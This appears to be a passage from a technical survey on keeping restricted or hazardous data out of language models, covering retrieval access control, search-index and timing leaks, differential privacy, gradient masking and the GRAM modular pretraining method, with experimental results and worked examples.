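This is weaker evidence against fine-tuning than it seems, because the fine-tuning service accepted only pairs of prompts and completions. The model fine-tuned on all the articles therefore learned to predict each sentence from the one before, and on arXiv it did worse than the untouched public model. In the Reddit experiments of Tiwari and colleagues, by contrast, fine-tuning on everything gave the lowest perplexity. They expect organisations to need both methods. Retrieval suits specific questions and fresh information, but it makes prompts longer and so more expensive. Fine-tuning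 is better for a writing style, specialised vocabulary or knowledge spread over many documents. They add that retrieval often works best if the search encoder and the language model are themselves fine-tuned, but fine-tuning them on private documents would put private data back into weights that everyone shares.

### When access rights change

Suppose ten people can read a document and one of them leaves the project. With one model per group, the document has shaped the models of up to 1,023 groups. The person who left belongs to 512 of those groups, and their models break the access rule until someone retrains them without the document. Wutschitz and colleagues point out that this much retraining tempts operators to save up changes and make them rarely, which leaves revoked access in force for longer. With the expert modules of Tiwari and colleagues, an operator can change the rule for a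 whole domain without retraining, by editing the access policy. But moving a single document to another domain means retraining the experts for both.

With retrieval, the operator changes the document's label, and the new label applies from the next search. The analysis assumes the change takes effect instantly. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) measured an average gap of 3.54 milliseconds between updating a document's metadata and updating its vector when two separate systems store them, and the gap grows when there are many updates. Passages retrieved before the change may also still be in the model's context, which can cause a longer delay.

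### Leaks from the search

The proof for retrieval assumes that the search uses only D_U. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (2026) makes the same assumption about services that host documents for several customers. If each account can query only its own organisation's index, outsiders learn nothing about that organisation's documents, however many accounts they combine. A leak then requires a failure, such as a misconfigured router or an overly broad index.

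But many systems search a shared index and remove forbidden results afterwards. *Entity-Collision* (Deng, 2026) describes how this went wrong in Engram, a memory store for AI agents. For a request for k results, Engram fetched the 5k best matches from everyone's notes, combined two rankings of them, and only then dropped the notes that the user could not read. The dropped notes therefore changed the order of the user's own notes, and if they filled all 5k places, the search returned nothing.

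Deng's repair drops Bob's notes before combining the rankings and renumbers the rest. In tests with three versions of Bob's notes, Alice's results and scores were bit-for-bit identical to those she got without any notes from Bob. But the repair as described still leaves two ways for Bob's notes to affect Alice's results. One is that the search cuts its list to 5k before the filter runs, so enough matching notes from Bob can push Alice's off the list.

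The other route is the word-matching score, which gives more weight to words that are rare across everyone's notes. The ranks come from these scores, so they can also depend on other users' notes. Deng mentions the shared statistics but considers them harmless because later steps use only the ranks. Suppose Alice searches by words alone for "Apollo Beta" and has two notes of equal length, one containing "Apollo" once and the other containing "Beta" once. If Bob has written many notes about Apollo, that word counts as common and Alice's Beta note comes first, whereas her Apollo note comes first if he has written many about Beta. A system that retrieves only one passage would therefore give the language model a different note depending on what Bob has written.

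The audit also found a cruder leak. Engram used a language model to extract facts from notes and stored the facts without an owner, so everyone could read them. Denning's join rule would have prevented this by giving each fact the label of the note it came from.

A safe search can discard forbidden documents first, then score each remaining one using only the query, the document and a public encoder. Comparing the query with every permitted document is slow in a large collection, so vector databases usually link each vector to its neighbours and follow the links. If the index includes forbidden documents, they affect the links and therefore which permitted documents the search finds, even when the database does the filtering. In a simulation of filter bugs over 1,000 queries, *Beyond Similarity Search* reports leakage of 0.2% when the application did the filtering and none when the database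 filtered by row, but forbidden documents could still have affected the results in both cases through a shared index.

*Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) calls an index pure for a role if the role may read every vector in it. Using only pure indexes for every role stops hidden documents, those the role may not read, from influencing a search through links. However, it duplicates shared documents, which takes 1.5 times the storage in the paper's example. *HONEYBEE* (2025) divides the data into partitions as a compromise. It answered queries up to six times faster than filtering a shared index and used 1.4 times the storage. Hidden documents can still affect the search in any partition that is not pure.

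Even when the search is safe, the answer's label can be too permissive. Wutschitz and colleagues let a user read an answer if that user may read all the retrieved passages. Suppose Alice writes alone and the system retrieves one passage, from the style guide. Charlie may read the answer under this rule. But the system would have retrieved a passage from the salary plan if it had matched better, so the answer also depends on the salary plan. The choice of passage is an implicit flow, like a gate's choice of experts. If Alice wants text that she can send to Charlie, the assistant should generate it for the group {Alice, Charlie} from the start.

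Response times can also leak information. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) describes attacks that reconstruct other users' prompts by timing the first token of a reply, which arrives sooner if the server can reuse its work on an earlier prompt. Retrieved passages are part of the prompt, so they are exposed to the same attacks.

### Differential privacy as declassification

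A single model trained on everyone's documents is still attractive, because it can learn patterns that no group could learn from its own files. Differential privacy makes such a model safer to share by limiting how much any one person's data can affect it. A randomised procedure f satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy at the level of users if, for every two data sets D and D′ that differ only in one user's data, and every set of outputs S,

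Pr[f(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[f(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The usual way to train with differential privacy is to limit the size of each contribution to the gradient and add random noise. Suppose the system would produce a certain phrase with probability one in a million without Bob's data. Leaving aside δ, which is normally tiny, Bob's data can raise this to at most 2.7 in a million if ε is 1, about 0.3% if ε is 8, and about 2.2% if ε is 10. In theory, only ε values up to about 1 give meaningful protection, according to Wutschitz and colleagues, but in practice values up to 10 have stopped known attacks.

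If ε and δ are both zero, differential privacy requires that changing one user's data leave the output distribution unchanged. Any data set can be turned into any other by changing one user's data at a time, so the output can't depend on private data. Wutschitz and colleagues treat this as equivalent to noninterference, assuming that all users may read the data they contribute. The equivalence holds only if the comparison is limited to data that the reader may not see. For example, retrieval satisfies noninterference even though Alice's answers depend on her own documents. Differential privacy with ε and δ at zero would forbid that dependence if applied to the whole collection.

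Wutschitz and colleagues classify differentially private training as declassification because any positive ε permits some leakage. The operator decides that a certain ε is safe enough and relabels the weights as public, after which an answer needs only the label of its prompt. Unlike a rule that releases only the average of some salaries, this declassification limits how strongly each person's data can affect the output but doesn't specify which facts are released. The operator also can't simply retrain when documents change, because each new model trained on the same people's data adds to the total leakage, so two models with ε = 4 each count as ε = 8 together.

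Wutschitz and colleagues did not train a differentially private model because the GPT-3 service did not offer private training. They used the ordinary fine-tuned model as a best case for how well a private model could score. On arXiv, it is not a best case, because the public model scored better, and a private model could have matched the public model by ignoring the articles completely.

### Secrets that several people share

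The guarantee covers one user's data at a time, but coworkers write about the same things. If ten people mention a secret project's code name in their emails, the model can still learn it after one person's emails are removed. For a group of k people, the bound grows from e^ε to e^(kε). With ε = 1, one person's data can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million phrase to at most 2.7 in a million, while ten people's data can raise it to as much as 2.2%. Removing duplicate texts helps, but it misses paraphrases, and the operator may not know which people share a secret. Wutschitz and colleagues therefore require contributions to be independent, which they consider unrealistic for people who work together.

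The problem is worse for whole security domains. In Tiwari and colleagues' Reddit experiments, each domain had between 3,000 and 900,000 text samples. Protecting even the smallest domain at ε = 8 would require protecting each sample at an ε of about 0.003. They cite accuracy losses of 1% to 40% when GPT-2 was fine-tuned with differential privacy that protected only single examples at ε = 8. They think differential privacy fits better where millions of users are each a separate domain, because training an expert for each would take too many resources.

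They also propose a relaxed definition, ε-noninterference, that keeps the access policy. For every prompt x, every set of outputs O, and every two data sets D and D′ that agree on all the domains in policy a,

Pr[M_D(a, x) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M_D′(a, x) ∈ O].

At ε = 0, this is the strict definition. Permitted domains can affect the answer without limit, while the hidden domains together can change the probability of any answer by at most a factor of e^ε. Because the comparison may replace all the hidden domains at once, a secret repeated across several of them gets the same protection as a secret in one. Tiwari and colleagues hope that allowing a little leakage would improve answers to questions outside a user's permitted domains, but they leave designing such a system to future work. The bound applies to each answer separately, so the system would probably have to count questions. A hundred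 answers at ε = 0.1 each could add up to ε = 10.

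## Gradient masks that confine data to part of a network

Expert modules and retrieval both rely on someone knowing which documents are restricted. For a company's code repositories, the access rules already specify this. Identifying the relevant documents is harder when a developer wants to remove a whole subject, such as dangerous virology, from a model trained on the open web, because relevant passages also appear in unlabelled documents. Gradient masks let the developer train one network on everything while steering what it learns from the labelled documents into a small set of weights, then delete those weights. Researchers call the data whose effects should disappear "forget data" and the rest "retain data".

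### Data filtering as the baseline

The simplest alternative is data filtering, which removes documents labelled as forget data before training. It gives noninterference for the documents it removes, because a document left out of training cannot change the weights. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) treats it as a gold standard for this reason.

The guarantee fails if the removed documents affect which others stay. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) uses a classifier to rank web documents by medical content, then removes the highest-ranked ones until it has removed 20% of all tokens. If an article at the top of the ranking is made longer, it fills more of this quota, so a borderline article further down may stay in the training set. This is an implicit flow from removed text to the weights. Removing every document above a fixed score avoids it, provided that the developer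 trained the classifier on other data.

Filtering also leaves in the training data any documents that the classifier misses. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that can be set to find 98% of the relevant documents. At that setting, more than half of what it flags is irrelevant, and removing everything it flags discards over 8% of the training data.

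### Choosing which weights an example changes

Gradient routing, the method that Cloud and colleagues introduced, controls which weights each example updates. Training normally computes gradients by working backwards from the loss through every intermediate result. Gradient routing multiplies each link in this backward calculation by a factor α, which can differ from one example to the next:

routed gradient at v = Σᵤ α(v, u) · (routed gradient at u) · ∂u/∂v

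The sum covers every result u that the network computes directly from v. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training, and an α of 0 blocks the link. The forward pass, the calculation that produces the prediction, stays as it was. In code, the method takes one extra line per layer:

`x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()`

The two terms add up to the activation `act`, so the prediction doesn't change. But `detach()` stops gradients from flowing through the second term, so the usual gradient is multiplied by the mask. A mask of 0 blocks the gradient, and a negative mask reverses its sign.

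Under gradient routing, an example may update only a few of the network's weights, but every weight can still help to predict it. In DEMix, by contrast, an example runs only through the expert for its own domain.

Cloud and colleagues tested the method on a model with 28 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. The forget data were the 20% of stories that mention trees, forests or woodland. They added 64 feedforward units to each of five layers, routed words typical of the forget stories to the new units, and deleted the units after training. A very short round of training on 64 retain stories then repaired some of the damage. When some forget stories were unlabelled, the method raised the loss on forget stories more than filtering did. It also made the model worse at the retain stories.

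The surviving weights in this test still depended on the forget stories. For the most strongly routed words, the mask multiplied gradients in the original part of those five layers by −0.75, so the original weights moved in the direction that made these words harder to predict. The other three layers had no mask.

The effect of a gradient mask also depends on whether it acts on activations or on weights. In a feedforward layer with only two weights, a and b, the activation is h = a·x and the output is b·h. If the gradient at the output is e, the gradient for b is e·h and the gradient for a is e·b·x. Only the gradient for a passes back through h, so masking gradients at activations like h, as Cloud and colleagues do, freezes a but lets b change. The mask also cuts off the gradient that earlier layers would have received through h, which distorts their training.

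Shilov and colleagues instead mask the gradients of the weights, which they call selective gradient masking. They compute every gradient as usual, then set the chosen ones to zero just before the update. This can freeze b as well as a, and the remaining weights get their normal gradients. The difference between the methods was large when they compared them on Wikipedia articles. The activation-masked model finished training with about the same losses as a filtered model a fifth of the way through training.

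### Three classes of training data

In each layer, Shilov and colleagues reserve 64 feedforward units and one of the 32 attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention calculation. The weights in these parts are the forget weights, and all other weights are the retain weights. Each training example belongs to one of three classes.

| Class of data | Forget weights in the forward pass | Weights that the example updates |
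|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget | Active | Forget weights only |
| Unlabelled | Active | All weights |
| Labelled retain | Set to zero | Retain weights only |

After training, Shilov and colleagues permanently set the forget weights to zero. The network is prepared for this because, during training, it has to predict the labelled retain examples without those weights.

The unlabelled class is meant for examples that the classifier is unsure about, but in the experiments it also contains most of the ordinary data. In a test that removes Spanish from a bilingual model, 75% of the English text is unlabelled when every label is correct. In a test that removes biology, 90% of the non-biology articles are unlabelled.

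### Why the mask does not give noninterference

The ablated model can depend on labelled forget examples even though they never update the retain weights. For example, suppose a model has two weights and predicts (r + f)·x, where r is a retain weight and f is a forget weight. Its loss is ½(prediction − target)², so both weights have the same gradient, (prediction − target)·x. Both weights start at 0, x is always 1, and the step size is 0.5.

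The first example is labelled forget and has target 3. The prediction is 0, which is 3 too low, so f rises to 1.5 while the mask keeps r at 0. The second example is unlabelled and has target 1. The prediction is now 1.5, which is 0.5 too high, so both weights fall by 0.25, and r ends at −0.25.

If only the forget example's target changes, from 3 to 1, then f rises to 0.5, the prediction for the ordinary example is 0.5 too low, and r ends at +0.25.

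| Target of the forget example | f after the forget example | r after the ordinary example, f active | r after the ordinary example, f set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The ablated model predicts r·x, which depends on the forget example even though no gradient from that example reached r. Training on the forget example changes f, which changes the model's prediction on the ordinary example and therefore the error that determines the update to r. Denning's join rule would detect this dependence because f is an input to the gradient for r, so the gradient inherits f's label.

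The last column shows the case where the ordinary example belongs to the labelled retain class. Setting f to zero in the forward pass makes the prediction 0 whatever the forget example contained, and r ends at 0.5 both times. Filtering out the forget example would also leave r at 0.5.

Later labelled retain examples reduce the dependence without removing it. Suppose one with target 1 follows each of the two runs in which f was active. Then r moves from −0.25 to 0.375 in the first run and from 0.25 to 0.625 in the second, so the gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25. Each further example of this kind halves the gap again. In a real network, many different weight settings predict about equally well, so the gap may stop shrinking.

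In the bilingual test, labelled Spanish text also has a more direct path into the ablated model. Spanish uses many tokens that English doesn't, so Shilov and colleagues let both languages update the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens. Ablation leaves the embeddings in place, along with the changes from Spanish text. In the biology test, the embeddings count as retain weights, which closes this path. But according to a footnote in the paper, forget and retain data share the weights of the normalisation layers, which rescale activations.

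### Absorption

Routing some labelled forget data to one region creates features there that are useful for related text. If the forget weights stay active for unlabelled data, these features also help predict unlabelled forget text, which leaves a smaller error for the other weights to learn from. Cloud and colleagues call this benefit absorption.

The two-weight model also shows this. Suppose the second example is a forget example with target 3 that nobody labelled as one. Because f is already at 1.5, the prediction is only 1.5 too low, and r rises to 0.75. If f had been set to zero, the prediction would have been 3 too low and r would have risen to 1.5, so absorption halves what r learns from the unlabelled example.

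Absorption therefore relies on the same dependence that breaks noninterference. The update to r depends on what f learned from labelled forget data. Setting f to zero for every unlabelled example removes this dependence, but it also prevents absorption.

In one experiment on larger models, Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single number among the activations at each position. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that number included Oregon, Colorado and Texas, which they had not routed. On the children's stories, they also tried DEMix with one expert for forget data and one for retain data. With incomplete labels, deleting the forget expert failed to remove the knowledge, because the retain expert alone predicted the unlabelled forget stories and so learned them in full.

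A test on virology is less clear. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens such as "virus" and "genome" in a model with 0.7 billion parameters and then deleted the units that had received them. After some retraining, the loss was 0.18 higher than before on virology papers but only 0.03 higher on general web text. Most of the increase remained when they left out the 20 routed tokens. A reader commenting on a forum post also titled *Gradient Routing* pointed out that the virology retraining had used the same two examples repeatedly, while the general retraining had used 32 different ones. The researchers agreed and retrained the model on its ordinary training mix instead. The general loss then returned almost to its old level, but the virology loss remained about 0.1 higher than it had been originally.

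Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in the gradients of the bilingual model. They ran test stories through it without any masks and compared the size of each gradient with the size of the weights it would change. Spanish stories gave the forget weights much larger updates than English stories did, but English stories gave the retain weights only slightly larger updates than Spanish stories did. They suggest that the direction of the updates, which they did not measure, matters too. They had trained this model with perfect labels, so the measurement shows how unlabelled Spanish would affect a network that had already separated the languages, not how well the languages separate when labels are missing during training.

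Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, found a further sign of absorption. They trained six models on Wikipedia, applying the masks in anywhere from none to all of the training steps. They then measured how far apart the activations for different subjects were in the complete network, without ablating the forget weights. With more masking, the activations for biology moved further from those for all other subjects. Activations for articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment also moved away from those for unrelated articles, a quarter to a third as far as biology did, although the masks treated the related and unrelated articles alike. Wybitul and colleagues suspect absorption is the cause, because the related articles contain unlabelled biology.

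### The bilingual test and the leakage metric

For the bilingual test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and Spanish, with the Spanish stories as the forget data. To imitate a classifier that misses documents, they moved a chosen share of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled class.

At every nonzero error rate tested, the masked model was worse at Spanish after ablation than a model trained with filtering, as intended. When 1% of the Spanish was missed, it was almost as bad at Spanish as a model trained with a perfect filter. But it was also worse at English than the filtered model, performing about as well as that model had 80% of the way through training.

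They also measured how much Spanish the ablated model had learned from the missed stories:

leakage = (Spanish tokens that give an ordinary model the same Spanish loss) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens in the masked run)

The numerator of the leakage ratio comes from comparing the masked model with ordinary models trained on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish. In one masked run, 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After ablation, this model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so its leakage was 965,000 divided by 144 million, or about 0.7%. Filtering has 100% leakage by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

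Leakage in the 64-million-parameter model stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Smaller models, down to 8 million parameters, leaked more. The trend is encouraging, but even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards.

Leakage measures retained skill, which is only one kind of influence. In the two-weight example with a forget target of 3, r ends at −0.25. Filtering gives 0.5, which is closer to 3, so a metric based on forget loss would show no leakage even though the forget example has changed r. The metric is also undefined when every Spanish story has a label, because its denominator is zero. The labelled stories can still affect the ablated model in that case, through the shared embeddings and the unlabelled English.

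### The Wikipedia test

In the second test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's classifier assigned the topics, and the forget data were the biology articles, 3.7% of the tokens. The researchers added no artificial errors, because articles on medicine or chemistry already contain some biology. They compared the masks with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

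To make the losses easier to interpret, they converted each one into a compute penalty. A 38% penalty means an ordinary model would need 38% less computation to reach the same loss.

| Test articles | Gradient masks | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (should be high) | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | 5% | −10% | −15% |

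The filters' penalties on general knowledge are negative because the filtered models used the freed computation to train on more of the remaining articles. The paper gives the masks' penalty as 5% in one place and 6% in another. The masks removed more biology than the strict filter did, with a much smaller penalty in related subjects, which fits the idea that absorption draws the biology out of medical articles. The pattern was similar when the forget data were articles on the military and warfare.

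Before measuring each model in this comparison, Shilov and colleagues fitted one extra number per token, using both forget and retain text, so that a few extremely low probabilities would not inflate the forget loss. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that even the filtered models were slightly exposed to biology articles before they were measured.

### Relearning

Someone with a model's weights can also train it on the removed subject again. Shilov and colleagues did this with an even mix of biology and other text, and counted the training steps until the model matched an ordinary one at biology. They also tested Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes a finished model so that forget text produces scrambled activations while retain text produces the usual ones.

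| Method | Steps to relearn biology | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Gradient masks | 350 | 92 million |

RMU mostly hid the knowledge, and a little training restored it. The masked model took as long to relearn it as the strictly filtered one, but it was also slightly worse at general knowledge, which could have slowed its relearning. Shilov and colleagues therefore repeated the test against filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match the masked model's general knowledge. In that comparison, the masked model took about as long as the weakly filtered one. Its biology loss fell faster at first, from which they infer that the masks had removed part of the knowledge only superficially.

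Slow relearning is useful in itself if the aim is to stop misuse, but it doesn't show that a model is independent of the forget data. Glarou and Jaggi trained models on web text from which they had filtered medical documents. In some of these models, after every 50 ordinary steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting a batch of the removed documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to match an unfiltered one. These are their results for models with about a billion parameters:

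| Method | Medical tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Filtering single tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering, with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

The counts are far lower than in the Wikipedia test, which used different models, text and fine-tuning settings. Relearning took about 20 times as much fine-tuning after suppression as after filtering alone. The suppressed model was the most resistant in this comparison, but it violates noninterference because the removed documents directly shaped its weights.

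### Making the guarantee exact

Gradient masks can guarantee that the retain weights do not depend on labelled forget data if the developer gives up the unlabelled class and meets two conditions. The forget weights must be zero in the forward pass for every example without a forget label. The mask must also block updates from forget examples to every weight that survives ablation, including embeddings and normalisation layers. The guarantee then follows by induction over the training steps.

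The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates, can also reveal information about the forget data. Shilov and colleagues used AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and shrinks the weights slightly at each step, so a weight can move even when its current gradient is zero. If a training step contains only forget examples, the retain weights still move, by an amount that doesn't depend on what those examples contain. Editing a forget document would then leave the ablated model unchanged, but adding enough documents to require another step would change it. In the terms used earlier, this hides a secret's value but not whether a secret exists. To hide both, the training program has to skip the retain weights entirely during forget steps and exclude those steps from any schedule that affects the retain weights.

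The ablated model is then the same as one trained with filtering, and it learns just as much from any forget text that isn't labeled. The remaining advantage over filtering is that one training run produces both a full model for vetted users and an ablated one for everyone else.

Shilov and colleagues' default settings suit this use poorly, because the full model was weak at biology even before ablation, with a compute penalty of 85%. They reduced this to 30% by reserving more units for biology and letting biology articles update the embeddings and the second matrix of each feedforward layer. But those shared weights remain after ablation, and the penalty on biology after ablation fell from 99% to 88%. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) develops the idea of getting several models from one training run by using separate modules for different subjects.

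## Removable modules for sensitive knowledge

Deleting one region of a network gives a developer two models, one with the sensitive knowledge and one without. Some developers need more than two because their customers need different knowledge. A vaccine laboratory may need virology but not cybersecurity, while a bank's security team needs the reverse. AI companies already use access tiers, in which vetted customers get models that others don't, but each tier covers a whole model, so customers get either every capability or a model that is weaker across the board. Filtering the training data separately for each kind of customer would be more precise, but every version would need its own full training run.

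In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues at AE Studio and Anthropic try to get all the versions from one run. They call their method gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM.

### How GRAM trains its modules

GRAM adds extra units to every feedforward layer, in one small group, or module, per sensitive subject. The large original part of the layer, called the core, is always active. If E₁ is the core and E₂ to E_N are the modules, the layer computes

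output = E₁(h) + m₂ · E₂(h) + … + m_N · E_N(h)

where h is the layer's input and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. The network has no router. The label on each batch of text determines the active modules during training, and the operator chooses them afterwards, so GRAM avoids the leak through a learned router.

The general weights are all the weights outside the modules, including the core, the attention layers and the embeddings. Two settings, the spread p and the robustness q, control what these weights learn from.

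| Batch | Active in the forward pass | Weights that the batch updates |
|---|---|---|
| General text | Core, plus one random module in a share q of batches | All active weights |
| Text on a sensitive subject | Core and that subject's module | The module always, the general weights in a share p of batches |

In the main test, p was 0.5, so training froze the general weights for only half of the sensitive batches. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives a simpler description, in which only the module learns from sensitive text.

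The random module prepares the network for users who have a module switched on. A virologist with the virology module on also asks ordinary questions, and the module still adds its output when the network answers them. If the module had never been active on general text during training, it could disrupt those answers.

### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues score their models by comparing them with a baseline, an ordinary network trained on all the data. They record the baseline's loss on each subject throughout training and fit a curve L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α), where s is the number of training steps. For any other model, the curve then gives the step at which the baseline had the same loss:

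compute ratio = (baseline steps to reach the model's loss) / (baseline steps to reach its own final loss)

Suppose the baseline trained for 10,000 steps. A model that predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did after 6,000 steps has a compute ratio of 0.6, or a compute penalty of 40%. Ideally the ratio would be at least 1 for subjects the model should keep and 0 for those it should lose. But even a model that has never seen a virology paper scores well above 0, because it learns grammar, common words and some biology from other text.

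### Children's stories

In the smallest test, Roland and colleagues trained a network with 26 million parameters on two million synthetic children's stories covering 48 topics. They gave four of the topics a module each. For comparison, they also trained five models on filtered data. One was trained without any of the four topics, and each of the others was trained with one of them added back.

| Topic | Filtered model that never saw the topic | GRAM, all modules off | GRAM, only this module on |
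|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Alien encounters | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Bygone eras | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Cultural traditions | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

In one sample, a boy named Samuel hears a strange whirring outside. The model had him find a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and tiny robots working in the fields when it was off. Removal is hard to detect for stories about bygone eras, because a model never trained on such stories already scored 0.90.

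The researchers also tested the two settings with the stories. Freezing the general weights for every sensitive batch (p = 0) gave scores of 0.69 on forgotten topics, 0.88 on retained ones and 0.90 on general stories. Never freezing them (p = 1) raised these scores to 0.89, 1.04 and 0.97, so better isolation came with some loss of general skill.

At q = 0, the model scored 0.98 on general stories with all modules off but only 0.87 with one on. With q between 0.4 and 0.8, both scores were about 0.93. At q = 1, the core came to rely on having a module on, and its score with all modules off fell to 0.79.

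### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and programs in Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialist code. Besides filtering, they compared GRAM with two cheaper methods:

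- LoRA on a filtered base first trains a model on general text only and freezes it. It then trains one adapter per subject, on a mixture of that subject and general text. LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation, and its adapters are products of two matrices, like those in *SEQR*.
- MaxEnt is an unlearning method. It takes a model trained on everything and trains it further, so that on forget text it spreads its predictions as evenly as possible over all tokens.

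They then acted as an attacker with access to the weights, fine-tuning each model on half a million tokens from each forgotten subject. That is about 1.3% of what the original training set contained on the subject. The attack could go over this text up to 200 times, and they kept the best result. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* gives these average compute ratios over five access settings, one with no sensitive subject and four with one each:

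| Method | General text | Retained subjects | Forgotten subjects | Forgotten subjects after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (five training runs) | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| LoRA on a filtered base | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

Before the attack, MaxEnt seemed to have removed more knowledge than filtering, but a little fine-tuning restored most of it. LoRA did as well as GRAM and resisted the attack slightly better. The researchers caution that short training on small amounts of sensitive text suits LoRA, which might fall behind with more.

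The scores behind these averages differ widely between subjects. With only virology switched on, GRAM scored 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. LoRA scored 0.72 on cybersecurity in the same setting, although its base model was never trained on the cybersecurity papers. Much of the knowledge needed to predict those papers evidently comes from general text, and neither method removes it. Roland and colleagues say filtering has the same limit, since some dangerous skills may overlap too much with useful ones for any method to separate them.

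### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

They repeated the comparison at seven sizes, keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. The table gives the compute ratio on the removed subjects, before and after the same attack.

| Parameters | Filtering | GRAM | LoRA on a filtered base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67, then 1.05 | 0.70, then 1.09 | 0.65, then 1.02 |
| 800 million | 0.49, then 0.58 | 0.49, then 0.61 | 0.48, then 0.57 |
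| 5 billion | 0.42, then 0.45 | 0.42, then 0.45 | 0.41, then 0.44 |

The trend is encouraging for all three methods, though each result at 5 billion parameters comes from a single run. The ratio also compares each model with a baseline of its own size. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* acknowledges that, in absolute terms, larger models are still better than smaller ones at the subjects they are supposed to have lost.

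Resistance to attack grew with model size partly because of how the test was designed. The attacker always had half a million tokens per subject, though a real attacker could collect more. Because larger models were trained on more data, those tokens amounted to about a fifth of the original text on each subject for the smallest models but only about 0.2% for the largest.

### Combining modules

Four modules give 16 possible settings, which filtering would need 16 training runs to match. Training never activated more than one module at a time, so it was uncertain whether several would work together. With all four on, GRAM's score on virology was 0.95, down from 0.98 with the virology module alone. Its score on general text fell from 0.96 to 0.90.

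Adding up four LoRA adapters did more damage, lowering the virology score from 0.95 to 0.78 and the general score from 0.95 to 0.76. The two methods tied only on Lisp, at 0.84. Roland and colleagues don't have a clear explanation for GRAM's advantage. One possible reason is that GRAM's core learned general text with different modules attached, whereas LoRA's frozen base never adjusted to any adapter.

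An operator can also switch a module partly on by multiplying its output by a number t between 0 and 1. Skill at the subject rose steadily with t, while performance on general text stayed the same. This might suit an intermediate access tier, but any t above 0 violates noninterference because it lets the subject's training data affect the answers.

### Half the labels missing

In the tests described so far, every document had a correct label. Roland and colleagues then removed the labels from half the training data for models with 400 million parameters. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled text as general text. GRAM kept every module active on it and updated all the weights.

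| Method | General text | Forgotten subjects | Forgotten subjects after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| LoRA on a filtered base | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The researchers attribute GRAM's lead over filtering to absorption, in which a module that already contains knowledge of a subject takes up most of what the model learns about it from unlabelled text. But the attack reduced that lead from 0.25 to 0.09, so much of the removed knowledge was easy to recover. They also leave open what happens when label errors depend on the content, which matters in practice because a classifier is more likely to miss an unusual virology paper than a typical one.

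### Applying the two-run test

If a developer trains GRAM twice, changing only the virology papers, and deletes the virology module both times, the two remaining models can give different answers. GRAM as tested therefore does not satisfy noninterference. Virology text can affect the remaining weights in several ways:

- Half of the virology batches update the general weights directly. GRAM drew on the virology papers about three times as often as their share of the data, so the general weights learned from roughly 60 million tokens of virology.
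- With q at 0.2 and four modules, the virology module is active on 5% of general batches. It therefore affects what the general weights learn there, as in the two-weight example, and would do so even if p were 0.
- The other modules learn alongside general weights that virology has already changed. The nuclear physics module therefore depends on virology papers too.
- The training program adds up gradients from several small batches before each update. Unless it freezes the right weights for each small batch separately, gradients from virology text can reach the general weights even when they should be frozen. The researchers consider this largely harmless, because those weights learn from sensitive text anyway. They fixed it for the 5-billion-parameter model but not for the 800-million one.
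- When labels are missing, unlabelled virology text updates everything.
- The researchers chose the learning rate and batch size by a score that gave half its weight to the four sensitive subjects. This is a narrow path, but it affects the filtered models and the LoRA bases as well.

This influence may explain why GRAM beat filtering on retained subjects. The researchers suggest that learning from all four subjects helped with each one. If so, a user with only virology switched on gets better answers partly because of nuclear physics papers that the user cannot access.

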